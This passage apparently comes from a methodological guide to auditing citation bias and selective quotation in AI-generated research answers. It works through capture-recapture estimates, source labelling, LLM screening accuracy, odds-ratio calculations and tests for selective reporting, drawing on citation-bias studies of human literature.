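The pool therefore lacks about six sources. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces it to an 1896 estimate of the number of fish migrating into a Danish fjord. Someone marks and releases a first catch, then takes a second. The share of marked fish in the second catch estimates the share of the population that was in the first.

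The estimate of 46 is imprecise. Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, recommend a version of the formula for small samples that also gives a margin of error. Here it again gives 46, with a 95% confidence interval that reaches up to 53. The lower end falls below 40, which is impossible because the auditor already has 40 sources. Webster and Kemp's formula, which uses different assumptions, gives an estimate of 7.5 missing sources, with a standard deviation of 4.7. The pool is probably missing between a couple of sources and a dozen.

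Large overlaps give much tighter estimates. Spoor and colleagues looked for clinical trials in ten years of the journal *Diabetic Medicine*, first by searching MEDLINE and then by checking the issues by hand. The searches found 150 and 123 articles, with 115 in common, for a total of 158. They estimated that they had missed two, with an interval from zero to six. *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews* reported a similar result for a review of trauma care that found 40 articles and was estimated to have missed about three.

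These estimates assume that a source found by one search is no more likely than any other to turn up in the second. In practice, two searches tend to find the same easy sources: papers in English, in well-known journals, with the obvious words in their titles. This increases the overlap, which is the denominator, so the estimated total is too low. For example, the same counts could arise if there were 60 relevant sources and the second search found 18 of the 32 that the first had found (56%) but only 8 of the 28 that it had missed (29%). The formula would still give 46.

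This estimate can be far too low, as figures from Figalová and colleagues show. They gave GPT-5.4 the same screening task twice, with the same instructions. Full-text reading had confirmed 316 papers in the collection as eligible. Each run kept about 261 of these, and 29 were kept by only one run, so together the runs kept about 275. From these counts, the formula gives a total of about 276, which suggests that the two runs missed one eligible paper. They actually missed about 40, because the second run repeated most of the first one's mistakes.

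Two searches for a candidate pool should therefore differ as much as possible. One could use keywords in a database while the other follows the references in known papers, or a librarian could do one and a model the other. The system's own retrieved documents can serve as one search if the auditor uses a different search engine for the other. Even then, Webster and Kemp warn that both searches may miss most of a group that is much harder to find, so the estimate is best treated as a minimum. It also cannot count unpublished studies.

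For selective quotation, it also matters which sources are missing. An auditor can label the 40 sources first and then make a separate estimate for each side, as in this invented split:

| Position | First search | Second search | In common | In hand | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 20 | 18 | 15 | 23 | 24 |
| Contrary | 12 | 8 | 3 | 17 | 32 |
| All together | 32 | 26 | 18 | 40 | 46 |

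The searches have found nearly all the supporting sources but perhaps only half of the contrary ones. The separate estimates add up to 56, so the single estimate of 46 was too low, and it hid the over-representation of supporting sources in the pool. But an overlap of three is far too small for a precise estimate. Webster and Kemp's formulas give an estimate of 20 missing contrary sources, with a standard deviation of about 20. It makes sense to search harder for contrary sources, using the terms their authors use, and then check whether the same effort finds more supporting ones.

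With more than two searches, an auditor can count how many sources appeared in exactly one search, exactly two and so on, and use those counts to estimate how many the searches all missed. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) takes this approach to help decide when to stop reading. The auditor can also fit statistical models of the overlap between searches, but the estimate can depend heavily on the choice of model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes a review of treatments to keep bile-duct stents open for which one model estimated 82 missing articles and another 127.

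### Labelling positions

A position label only makes sense relative to a precisely worded claim. "The supplement works" is too vague, because a trial that found colds ending two hours sooner could count for or against it. "The supplement shortens colds in healthy adults by at least half a day" is precise enough. The auditor must also write down a rule for uncertain results before reading the trials.

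One workable rule labels each trial by its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fits the trial's data reasonably well. A trial supports the claim if its whole interval is at or above half a day, opposes it if the whole interval is below half a day, and is neutral otherwise.

| Trial | Days by which colds were shorter (95% interval) | Authors' conclusion | Label from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
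| A | 1.1 (0.7 to 1.5) | The supplement is effective | Supports |
| B | 0.1 (−0.2 to 0.4) | The supplement has no benefit | Opposes |
| C | 0.6 (−0.5 to 1.7) | The supplement is not effective | Neutral |
| D | 0.2 (0.1 to 0.3) | The supplement significantly shortens colds | Opposes |

Trial C is easy to mislabel because its paper concludes that the supplement has no benefit. The trial found no statistically significant benefit, but it was too small to rule out a benefit of a day and a half. In trial D, the effect is probably real but too small to support the claim. If the claim were that the supplement shortens colds at all, trial D would support it and trial B would become neutral. Changing the wording of the claim after seeing the answer could therefore change the audit's result.

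A study's data may not support its authors' conclusion, so it's worth labelling both. *Collecting data*, another chapter of the Cochrane Handbook (Li, Higgins and Deeks, 2024), lists the authors' key conclusions separately from a study's results. In an audit, the label from the authors' conclusion is better for testing whether a system favours sources that appear to agree with its answer, because a system that reads mostly abstracts will see that conclusion. The label from the data is better for judging what the reader should have learned. If an answer cites trial D as proof that the supplement is worth taking, the reader is misled even though the fault began with the trial's authors.

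The neutral label should not cover every source that is hard to classify. In *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* (2026), readers could mark a paper as fulfilling a criterion, refuting it, leaving it uncertain or not examining it, and the total score counted both of the last two as zero. An audit needs to keep them separate. A trial that tested the claim and was inconclusive belongs in the pool because it may weaken confidence in a firm answer, but a trial that never tested the claim should be removed.

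### Quality and duplicate studies

Quality needs its own label, independent of position. For randomised trials, Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool has reviewers look for problems in five areas:

- how the researchers assigned people to groups
- departures from the planned treatment
- missing results
- how the researchers measured the outcome
- whether they chose which results to report

Reviewers using the tool explain each judgement with details of what happened in the study. An auditor can use the tool's headings to label weak trials. Labelling these trials is safer than deleting them from the pool, because the auditor can then check whether the answer left out weak trials on both sides or only on one.

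The remaining task is to find sources that describe the same study. Page and colleagues distinguish between a study (the investigation itself), a report (any document about it) and a record (a database entry for a report). Cochrane counts studies, so a trial's conference abstract, main paper and follow-up paper together count as one.

Counting each document as a separate source can overstate both an answer's support and its omissions. If an answer cites a trial's main paper, a press release about it and a news story based on the release, it seems to have three supporting sources but has only one. If a contrary trial has three papers and the answer cites one of them, counting papers would record two omissions when there were none.

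Li and colleagues note that reports of one trial may share no authors, fail to mention each other and even give different results. They suggest linking such reports by comparing trial registration numbers, authors, funders, locations, details of the treatment, numbers of participants and dates. Registration numbers are the easiest for software to match. The extra reports are worth keeping because a follow-up paper may contain a qualification that the main paper lacks.

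Published reviews need separate treatment. Counting a review of all ten supplement trials as another trial would count some evidence twice. But an answer that cites the review and reports that half the trials found no benefit has included the contrary evidence, even if it cites none of the contrary trials. The auditor can list reviews separately and read what the answer took from them.

### How well language models do this work

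Building and labelling this set takes a lot of time. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) cites earlier research in which a person needed about 89 seconds to screen one title and abstract. At that speed, 1,000 records would take one person about 25 hours, or two independent screeners about 50 hours in total. Someone auditing hundreds of answers would have to automate at least part of the work.

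Figalová and colleagues had a lead reviewer, a team of four trained assistants and several models screen the same 1,131 titles and abstracts. GPT-5.4 did about as well as the people, with the lead reviewer, the team and both GPT-5.4 runs each keeping 82% to 83% of the eligible papers. Gemini 3.1 kept 84%, but only by sending 57% of all records for full reading, compared with 42% to 45% for the others. These recall figures may be somewhat too high, because an eligible paper that nobody selected for full reading could not count as missed.

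The models also missed more eligible papers when they received the whole collection in one file than when they received it in batches. The two identical GPT-5.4 runs disagreed on 94 records. Keeping every paper that either run accepted would have raised recall to about 87% with little extra work, but would still have missed about one eligible paper in eight.

Recall varies widely from one review to another:

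- In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews*, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash found at least 90% of the eligible studies in each of five reviews, while Qwen 2.5 found between 77% and 89%.
- Two newer Llama models managed only 67.5% and 80% in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, which judged neither accurate enough to exclude papers unaided.
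- Small models found every study that reviewers finally included in *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews*, but they let in many irrelevant ones as well.

When a model screens sources for an audit, including too many is better than including too few, because a person can remove irrelevant sources later but will never see the ones the model rejected.

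Newer models may not solve the problem. Huotala and colleagues compared eight newer models with seven older ones on software engineering reviews. The average match with the reviewers' decisions rose only from 0.347 to 0.365, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no better than chance. Results varied more between reviews than between models, so an auditor can't rely on a recall figure from another subject and has to test the model on a sample from the question at hand.

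The models also agreed with each other much more than they agreed with the reviewers, with an average of 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The two scales are not directly comparable, and some of this agreement comes from easy rejections, because most records in a search are irrelevant. Still, it suggests that a second model is a poor substitute for a second independent screener. When the models judged each inclusion rule separately and software combined the judgements, accuracy fell only slightly, and this method gives an auditor a reason for every exclusion.

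There is less evidence on position labelling. The closest test is *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, which used 24 papers with conflicting findings on whether a virus related to one found in mice causes breast cancer. Three experts read each paper and answered questions about it, including whether it fulfilled or refuted each criterion for showing that a microbe causes cancer. GPT-5 and the cheaper GPT-5 Nano agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. Two Gemini 2.5 models often credited papers with fulfilling criteria when the experts did not. In an audit, that error would cause contrary or neutral sources to be labelled as supporting.

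The experts were also an imperfect standard. At least two of the three agreed on 92% of multiple-choice questions, but on a question with four options, three people guessing at random would do so 63% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.34. The researchers thought alpha was too harsh with so few raters and designed their own measure. A low alpha is still a reason to have two people label the same sources and to publish how often they disagree.

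Assessing quality and spotting contradictions within a paper were two of the models' weakest areas. Both weaknesses matter here because a labeller has to notice when a paper's conclusion does not match its data, as in trial D. The study used its own questionnaire instead of Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool, so it doesn't show how reliably a model would apply that tool.

For now, models can sensibly run the searches, remove duplicates and reject clearly irrelevant records, with instructions to keep anything doubtful. People can then check a random sample of the rejected records, but a small sample can miss many relevant sources. If a model rejects 800 records and a person finds nothing relevant in a sample of 100, up to about 3% of the rejected records could still be relevant. That would be 24 sources, compared with the 40 in the pool.

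Models can also propose position labels and quote the passage behind each one. People should confirm these labels for every source in a small pool, because a few wrong ones can create an apparent citation bias or hide a real one. They should also make the quality judgements themselves. Checking 40 sources is manageable, and it is most useful to start with the uncited sources that the model labelled neutral, since a misread contrary trial is likely to be among them.

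## Testing whether agreeing sources are cited more often

With a labelled pool of sources, an auditor can compare how often an answer cites those on each side. Researchers have made this comparison for human authors since at least 1987, and their studies show how to do it and how it can go wrong.

### Counting the citations that authors could have made

Most of the recent studies use a claim-specific citation network. The researchers choose one claim, such as "swimming in chlorinated pools causes asthma in children", and collect every paper they can find that addresses it. In the network, each paper is a point and each citation is an arrow from the citing paper to the cited one.

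Citation totals are a poor guide to bias, because an early paper has had more chances to be cited than a late one. The better studies therefore also count the citations that authors could have made but did not. Suppose three papers appeared in 2003, 2006 and 2010. The 2006 paper could cite one earlier paper and the 2010 paper could cite two, which makes three possible citations. Each possible citation is one observation, recorded as made or not made. The researchers then test which features of the earlier paper make a citation more likely.

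*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) made the method well known, using a simpler comparison. It examined the claim that muscle fibres produce β-amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, in patients with a muscle disease called inclusion body myositis. The citation network had 242 papers and 675 citations. Ten of the papers contained experimental data that bore directly on the claim. Four supported it and six weakened or refuted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten, or about 50 each, while the six critical papers received about two each. Papers that used animals or cell cultures as models of the disease gave the supportive four an even larger share, 31 of 32 citations.

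Better research does not seem to explain why the supportive papers were cited more. Greenberg found serious technical weaknesses in them, including a failure to report how many muscle fibres were affected. The authors' reputation doesn't explain it either, since one laboratory produced all four supportive papers and two of the neglected ones. Later authors often reached the data through review articles, and 63% of all citation chains in the network ran through a single review. A research agent that starts from such a review and follows its references could inherit the same selection.

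In *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water*, Duyx, Urlings and colleagues (2017) applied the fuller method to the asthma claim. They found 36 articles that could have cited one another 570 times and did so 191 times. Articles whose authors concluded that swimming was linked to asthma received 42% of their possible citations, compared with 32% for those whose authors concluded it was not. After adjusting for whether an article reported data or only discussed other people's, the odds of citation were 1.8 times as high for articles supporting a link (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 2.9).

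That result is fragile. Without the adjustment, the ratio was 1.4 and the interval included 1, which would mean no difference. The ratio was also 1.4 when the researchers classified articles by their data instead of their authors' conclusions. The two classifications often disagreed, because authors drew a positive conclusion from 40% of the negative results. Other influences were much stronger. For example, the odds of a citation were about five times as high when the two articles shared an author.

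A larger citation network gave a clearer result. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A* (Urlings, Duyx and colleagues, 2019) identified 169 publications on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, with 12,432 possible citations among them, of which 808 occurred. Publications that concluded the chemical was harmful were about 1.5 times as likely to be cited as those that concluded it was not. Sixty publications had no citations and two had more than 50 each. The effect remained when the researchers removed those two, so they alone did not produce it.

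For both networks, the researchers avoided searching reference lists for extra papers, because that method finds only papers that somebody has already cited. If positive studies attract more citations, auditors who include reference lists in their searches will have too many positive studies in their pool.

The most comprehensive summary is *Scientific citations favor positive results* (Duyx, Urlings and colleagues, 2017), a meta-analysis (a statistical synthesis of results) covering 52 studies of citation bias. Articles with statistically significant results received 1.6 times as many citations as the others (interval 1.3 to 1.8). Articles whose authors explicitly said they had found support for their hypothesis received 2.7 times as many (2.0 to 3.7). The evidence was strongest in biomedicine and weakest in the natural sciences.

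Gøtzsche (2021) points out in *Citation bias* that the meta-analysis omitted two studies from his own research, although one of its search terms finds both. Both studies reported bias, so adding them would probably not have weakened the overall finding. The effect does not appear in every field, however. *Citation bias and other determinants of citation in biomedical research* (2021), a later study by the group that did the meta-analysis, found evidence of citation bias in four of six networks.

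### A taste for positive results or for agreement

Most of these figures describe a general preference for positive results, which could lead authors on both sides of a dispute to cite the same papers. A model arguing a case might instead prefer sources that agree with its conclusion. Suppose someone asks it to explain why the supplement from the earlier example does not shorten colds. If it preferred positive results, it would still cite the favourable trials more often, but if it preferred agreeing sources, it would more often cite the trials that found no benefit.

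Researchers use "concordance" to mean citing studies that share one's own conclusion. It resembles selective quotation by a language model more closely than a preference for positive results does, and the two do not always occur together. In the bisphenol A network, Urlings and colleagues found no sign of concordance (odds ratio 1.06, interval 0.79 to 1.42). Authors who thought the chemical harmless apparently favoured studies that reported harm about as much as everyone else did. The asthma network also showed little concordance.

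Trinquart, Johns and Galea (2016), in *Why do we think we know what we know?*, classified 269 reports on whether cutting a population's salt intake prevents heart disease, strokes or deaths. Of these, 54% supported the claim, 33% contradicted it and 13% were inconclusive. The odds of citing a report were 1.51 times as high (1.38 to 1.65) when it had reached the same conclusion as the report citing it. A simple citation count would not have revealed this bias. Supportive and contradictory reports received similar numbers of citations because the two sides' preferences for agreeing sources roughly cancelled out.

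Systematic reviews of salt were also selective. Reviews that reached a supportive conclusion included 44% of the supportive primary studies, while the other reviews included 23%. An auditor who uses one of these reviews as a ready-made pool of sources may therefore inherit its selection.

The research on fat-controlled diets is the closest human parallel to an AI audit, because many texts drew on the same few sources. By 1984, only four randomised trials had tested whether changing the fat in heart patients' diets prevented further heart disease. One trial, from Oslo, supported the diets and three did not. *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* (Leng, 2018) found 62 reviews that discussed at least one of these trials. Of these reviews, 28 supported the diets, 17 opposed them and 17 were neutral.

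All 28 supportive reviews cited the Oslo trial, and 23 of them cited none of the other three trials. Together, the 28 reviews made 9 of 84 possible citations (11%) to those three contrary trials. Neutral reviews made 57% of their possible citations to them.

A preference for positive results can't explain that gap, because it should have affected every group of reviews. Concordance doesn't fully explain the citations either, since the opposing reviews cited the Oslo trial 71% of the time but made only 51% of their possible citations to the trials that agreed with them. Leng finds that neither explanation fits all the reviews. Both tendencies may have been present, since they would have reinforced each other among supporters of the diets and counteracted each other among opponents.

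| Claim | Possible citations | More citations for positive results? | More citations for agreeing sources? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorinated pools cause childhood asthma | 570 | Weak evidence, ratio 1.8 | Little sign |
| Bisphenol A harms human health | 12,432 | Yes, about 1.5 times | No, ratio 1.06 |
| Cutting salt benefits populations | Not reported | No clear difference | Yes, ratio 1.51 |
| Fat-controlled diets help heart patients | 248 | Yes, among opponents of the diets too | Yes among supporters, no among opponents |

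To tell a tendency to cite agreeing sources from a tendency to cite positive findings, an auditor needs answers that reach different conclusions. If every answer is yes, the sources with positive findings are also the agreeing ones, and no statistical method can separate the two tendencies. The sample should therefore include questions where the system concludes that a treatment fails, a policy has no effect or a chemical is safe.

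Some of the reasons people cite sources that agree with them apply less to models. In the asthma network, one research group wrote 12 articles, 11 of them positive, and another wrote nine, none of them positive. When members of such groups cite their own earlier work, they are therefore citing work that agrees with them. Self-citation mostly can't explain the same pattern in a chatbot, which has no earlier papers to promote.

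### Calculating the odds ratio

Suppose that after the auditor sets aside neutral sources, the pool for one question contains 20 sources that support the answer's conclusion and 20 that oppose it. The answer cites 12 of the supporting sources and 4 of the opposing ones.

The odds that the answer cites a supporting source are 12 to 8, or 1.5. The odds for a contrary source are 4 to 16, or 0.25. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second:

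$$\frac{12/8}{4/16} = \frac{1.5}{0.25} = 6$$

The answer cites 60% of the supporting sources and 20% of the contrary ones, so a supporting source is three times as likely to appear, although the odds ratio is six. Odds ratios and ratios of percentages are close only when citations are rare, as in the bisphenol A network, where authors made 6.5% of the possible citations. In a small pool it makes sense to report both.

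The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 25. It excludes 1, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the data are consistent with anything from a mild preference to a very strong one. The calculation also treats the 40 citation decisions as independent, but a system may find several sources through one query, in which case the correct interval is wider.

### When better sources happen to agree

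The supporting sources might also be better. In that case an answer that chose purely on quality would cite more of them, and the odds ratio would exceed 1 without any bias. Splitting the pool by quality shows whether this has happened. Here is one way in which the same 40 sources could divide:

| Quality | Supporting sources cited | Contrary sources cited | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 11 of 14 | 3 of 4 | 1.2 |
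| Low | 1 of 6 | 1 of 16 | 3.0 |
| All | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 6.0 |

The answer cites 78% of the high-quality sources and 9% of the low-quality ones. Most supporting sources are high-quality and most contrary ones are low-quality, so citing high-quality sources more often produces much of the apparent bias.

The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the two quality groups into one ratio while comparing sources only with others of similar quality. For each group, the auditor multiplies the supporting sources cited by the contrary sources not cited and divides by the number of sources in the group. The sum of these results goes on top. The bottom uses the opposite products, the supporting sources not cited times the contrary sources cited:

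$$\frac{\frac{11 \times 1}{18} + \frac{1 \times 15}{22}}{\frac{3 \times 3}{18} + \frac{5 \times 1}{22}} \approx 1.8$$

The ratio falls from 6 to about 1.8, with an interval of roughly 0.3 to 12. Differences in quality could explain why the answer cites supporting sources more often, but 40 sources are too few to tell whether bias also contributes. Only four of the contrary sources are of high quality, so one more citation among them would change the result noticeably.

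An auditor can't assume that quality explains citation, though. *Don't Let the Truth Get in the Way of a Good Story* looked at a handful of studies on whether stress at work causes heart disease. Studies that reported a higher risk received more citations, but higher-quality studies did not. Adjusting for quality would also hide a bias if the labellers had rated contrary trials lower because they doubted the results.

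Publication date can also make citation look selective. Gøtzsche describes an analysis in which reviews of pneumonia vaccines were twice as likely to cite unsupportive trials as supportive ones. All seven trials in adults from before 1980 were supportive, and six of the seven later ones were not, so reviewers who simply preferred recent research would have produced the same pattern without any bias against the vaccines.

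Adjusting for too much is also a mistake. Jannot, Agoritsas and colleagues (2013) compared 458 medical articles and found that those with significant results received 2.14 times as many citations as the rest. After they adjusted for the journal's impact factor, a measure of how often its articles are cited, the ratio fell to 1.14 and was compatible with no effect. Significant results may still have contributed to the difference, because they may help an article get into a prestigious journal, which then brings it citations. Gøtzsche argues that the journal is then part of how the bias works, so adjusting for it can remove a real effect.

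A source's position in the search results raises the same difficulty for systems that search the web. If an agent searches for "supplement shortens colds", favourable trials may rank highest because of the wording. Adjusting for search position would remove this bias from the figures, but the reader would still see a one-sided answer. To test whether the whole system is biased, the auditor should not adjust for search position. Adjusting for it tests only whether the model favours agreeing sources among those the search ranked equally high.

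### Wrong labels

Random mistakes in the position labels make a bias look smaller. If a labeller reverses 10% of the labels in the unsplit table without regard to which sources the answer cited, the expected result is:

| Label after errors | Cited | Not cited |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 11.2 | 8.8 |
| Contrary | 4.8 | 15.2 |

The odds ratio drops from 6 to about 4. With 20% of the labels reversed, it would be about 2.8. An audit that relies on a careless labeller can therefore miss a substantial bias, so a low ratio is evidence of little bias only if the labels are accurate.

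*Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested model judges on a related task, sorting sentences from research papers by whether they cited earlier work in support, in contrast or in passing. On 90 sentences, one model matched the majority view of three human annotators 73% of the time, and a second matched it 60% of the time. If the better judge's mistakes were all complete reversals, a true odds ratio of 6 would be measured as about 2.2. Most of the disagreements involved the neutral category, which would reduce the ratio less. The models labelled how a sentence used a source, not what the source had found, so their accuracy on trial results could be higher or lower.

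Labelling mistakes that depend on the answer are more dangerous, because they can make an unbiased answer look biased or exaggerate a small bias. Suppose the labeller knows which sources the answer cited and, for that reason, marks two of the four cited contrary sources as supporting. The answer then appears to cite 14 of 22 supporting sources and 2 of 18 contrary ones, and the odds ratio rises from 6 to 14. Hiding the answer from the labeller prevents this.

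Even a correct label doesn't show how the answer used the source. Greenberg describes a paper that found no β-amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirming the claim. In an odds ratio, each would count as citing contrary evidence, although none told readers about the contrary findings. An answer should count as citing contrary evidence only if it reports what the source found.

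### How little one answer can prove

Many questions have far fewer than 40 sources. With five on each side, an answer that cites three at random will take all three from one particular side 8.3% of the time:

$$\frac{5}{10} \times \frac{4}{9} \times \frac{3}{8} \approx 0.083$$

For four citations the figure is 2.4%, the basis for the estimate of about 2% for the supplement answer. For five it is 0.4%. An answer with three citations therefore cannot give strong evidence of bias in a pool of this size, however one-sided it is.

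These figures apply only if the auditor named the side in advance, for example because the user's question hinted at it. If the auditor would have been equally suspicious had all the cited sources been contrary, the chance of a one-sided result doubles, to 16.7% for three citations and 4.8% for four.

The same problem is worse when the system draws its conclusion from the sources it happens to cite. For each question, a system with no preference might pick three of the ten sources at random and adopt the view that most of those three support. Every answer would then cite at least two sources that agree with it and at most one that doesn't. Over many questions, the system would cite 43% of the agreeing sources and 17% of the contrary ones, an odds ratio of about 3.8.

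Leng points out that the diet reviewers may have formed an opinion and then chosen evidence to suit it, or they may have known only some of the trials and formed an opinion from those. Only the first case involves a preference for agreeing sources, and we can't tell the two apart from citations alone.

An auditor can deal with this by choosing the side before seeing the answer, or by changing the suggested conclusion experimentally. If neither is possible, a simulation can provide a fairer baseline. For each answer, software randomly draws as many sources as the answer cited and assigns the conclusion that most of them support. It then calculates the odds ratio. After thousands of repetitions, the auditor can see whether the real system's ratio is higher than random choice would produce. In the example, random choice could plausibly produce a ratio of 4, but not 15.

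### Pooling many questions

Combining questions gives the test more power, but adding all the sources into one table can be misleading. Suppose a system answers two questions without favouring either side:

| | Supporting sources cited | Contrary sources cited |
|---|---|---|
| Question A, long answer | 12 of 16 | 3 of 4 |
| Question B, short answer | 1 of 4 | 4 of 16 |
| Added together | 13 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

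The answer to question A cites three-quarters of the sources on each side, and the answer to question B cites a quarter of each. The combined table still gives an odds ratio of 3.4, because question A has both the longer answer and mostly supporting sources.

A multilevel model avoids most of this problem by giving each answer its own baseline. Duyx and Urlings used such models for their networks, treating the possible citations as grouped under the paper that could have made them. In an AI audit, the answer takes the place of the citing paper. One version is:

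$$\log \frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha + u_j + \beta \cdot \text{agrees}_{ij} + \delta \cdot \text{positive}_i + \gamma \cdot \text{quality}_i$$

Here *p* is the probability that answer *j* cites source *i*. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of citation, and *α* is its average level. The term *u* is higher for answers that cite more sources. "Agrees" is 1 if the source shares the answer's conclusion and 0 if it opposes it, while "positive" is 1 if the source found an effect, whatever the answer concluded. The most important number is *β*, because *e* raised to the power of *β* is the odds ratio for concordance after allowing for the other features. The *δ* term measures a general preference for positive results.

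If ten questions each produced the same table as the worked example, with 12 of 20 supporting and 4 of 20 contrary sources cited, pooling them would narrow the interval around the odds ratio of 6 from between 1.5 and 25 to between about 3.8 and 9.4. Real questions will differ, and the system may be biased on some subjects but not others. The model can account for this by letting *β* vary between questions, which widens the interval but reflects the uncertainty more accurately.

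Detecting smaller biases takes many more sources. To have an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.5, similar to the bisphenol A result, an auditor would need roughly 20 questions with 40 sources each, if the answers cite about 40% of them. With ten sources per question and three citations per answer, the auditor would need 80 to 90 questions. Either design requires roughly 800 to 900 labelled sources. Asking the same question repeatedly takes less labelling because the labels can be reused, but it improves the estimate only for that question.

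When a full model isn't practical, an auditor can use a simpler test from 1987. Gøtzsche examined reports of drug trials in patients with arthritis and checked whether positive trials made up a larger share of each report's references than of all the earlier trials available to its authors. The share was larger in 44 reports, smaller in 22 and the same in 10. If authors had been equally likely to lean either way, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Applying this sign test to answers takes only a calculator, but the test ignores quality and treats a slight lean the same as an extreme one.

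### References chosen by language models

The full test needs a fixed pool of sources for each claim, a label for each source's position on the claim, and a count of the citations that each answer could have made. Nobody seems to have published such a test on language models. *Search Shapes Conclusions* compares a pool with the documents that research agents opened, which is a step before citation.

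Many studies report a "citation bias" in models, but they usually mean a preference for prominent papers rather than for papers that agree with a conclusion. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises experiments in which models favoured papers that were already highly cited or came from prestigious venues. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked references from ten models and found that the typical genuine reference had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for the typical paper in the same fields. The models also over-represented papers that are free to read.

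A preference for famous papers could lead a language model to favor particular findings. If human authors cite positive studies more often, a language model that picks highly cited papers will pick too many positive ones, even if it doesn't favor positive findings in themselves. In a multilevel model of the kind above, this would appear as a general preference for positive results, not as concordance. Auditors should therefore also be wary of adjusting for a source's citation count, since the bias may operate through it.

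The most relevant evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who tested whether models cite as critically as people do. They took 1,746 papers from language-processing conferences and removed the nearly 64,000 sentences that contained citations. They gave six models the surrounding text and the number of works cited, and had them write a replacement for each sentence with references of their own. A model judge labelled the original and the replacement separately.

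About 19% of the human sentences cited work to contrast or disagree with it, compared with 10.7% to 17.2% of the models' sentences. When the human sentence was contrasting, the model's replacement was supportive in 12.5% to 31.1% of cases, while the opposite change happened in 3.6% to 7.6%. In one example, the human sentence cited a paper as evidence that language models fail to use an understanding of other minds when making decisions. In its replacement, GPT-5.1 cited a different paper and wrote that models can develop such an understanding.

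The task itself may explain some of this shift. A model that can't see the missing sentence may write a bland one, which would reduce the number of contrasting citations. But blandness should also have reduced supportive citations, and five of the six models produced more of those than the human authors did. Human annotators found the same shift in a sample of GPT-5.1's sentences, so it isn't an artifact of the judge. Giving GPT-5.1 web search made essentially no difference.

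These results make a test for concordance worthwhile, but they can't replace one. A "contrasting" citation in this study can be to a rival method that the citing paper claims to outperform, which isn't contrary evidence in the way that a trial finding no benefit is. The study also had no pool of sources for each claim, so it can't show whether the models neglected contrary papers or described them more favorably. The models are also well behind current ones, and the papers all come from one field.

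### What software can do

Matching citations to the pool is largely automatic. For the asthma network, software matched references by DOI, a permanent identifier for publications, or by details such as the first author, year and page number. The researchers checked the results by hand and found no errors.

References written from a model's memory are harder to match. Liu and colleagues could link 86.7% of the human references to a database entry but only 39.5% to 81.9% of the models' references, partly because the models had invented or garbled some of them. An invented reference can't match anything in the pool, so the auditor should count it separately as a fabrication. Answers with web links avoid much of this problem, although software must recognise when two addresses lead to the same article.

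Software can also pair each answer with every source it could have cited, calculate the odds ratios and run the simulations. People still have to choose the claims and decide which features are legitimate reasons for citing a source.

Software is especially useful for checking how much the result depends on individual decisions. It can remove the most frequently cited source, as Urlings and colleagues did with the two famous bisphenol A papers, or change each doubtful label in turn. In the 40-source example, relabelling two of the cited supporting sources as contrary lowers the odds ratio from 6 to 3.3, with an interval of about 0.9 to 12.5. If two such labels are in doubt, the auditor can't claim to have shown a bias.

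## Adapting systematic reviewers' tests for selective reporting

An answer that cites both sides of its candidate pool evenly can still mislead if the pool is lopsided. Researchers' findings often influence which studies they publish and which results they include. Systematic reviewers have several tests for this selective reporting. An auditor can use them to judge how far to trust the pool, and can adapt some of them to examine the answer.

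### Where a contrary result can disappear

Suppose that researchers actually ran 14 trials of the cold supplement, of which five found a benefit and nine found none. Contrary results could then disappear at three points:

- **Publication bias:** the researchers never publish four of the nine unfavourable trials. An auditor can find only the other ten, with five on each side.
- **Outcome reporting bias:** one published trial also recorded stomach upsets and found more of them among people taking the supplement, but its authors left this out of their paper.
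- **Selective quotation:** the chatbot cites four of the favourable trials and none of the five published contrary ones.

Only the selective quotation comes from the model. Even a fair summary of all ten published trials would make the supplement look better than it is, because it would leave out the unpublished trials, which the model could hardly have reported.

Publication bias and outcome reporting bias still matter to an audit because they distort the pool of sources. In this example, the audit would count five omitted contrary trials, although the reader is missing nine. Outcome reporting bias can also cause a source to be mislabelled. If a trial's main result was disappointing and the paper reports only a favourable secondary one, a labeller who reads the paper will mark the trial as supporting.

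Both problems are common in medicine. *Outcome reporting bias in trials* (Kirkham, Altman and colleagues, 2018) cites research in which statistically significant outcomes had 2.2 to 4.7 times the odds of being fully reported that other outcomes had. In an earlier study, the same group suspected that 96 of 283 Cochrane reviews (34%) included at least one trial with outcome reporting bias. Reporting of harms was worse, and in 252 of 322 reviews at least one eligible study gave no data on the main harm that the reviewers wanted to assess.

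More subtly, researchers may try several analyses and publish the most impressive, so that the result is available but probably exaggerated. An auditor can treat this as a fault in the source's quality, which Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool for single trials already covers.

### Comparing papers with trial registries

Many laws and journal policies require researchers to register a trial and its planned outcomes in a public database. The largest such database, ClinicalTrials.gov, keeps every version of each record. A reviewer lists the planned outcomes from the last version before the trial began and looks for each one in the published paper. A trial that finished years ago and has neither a paper nor posted results may be a case of publication bias.

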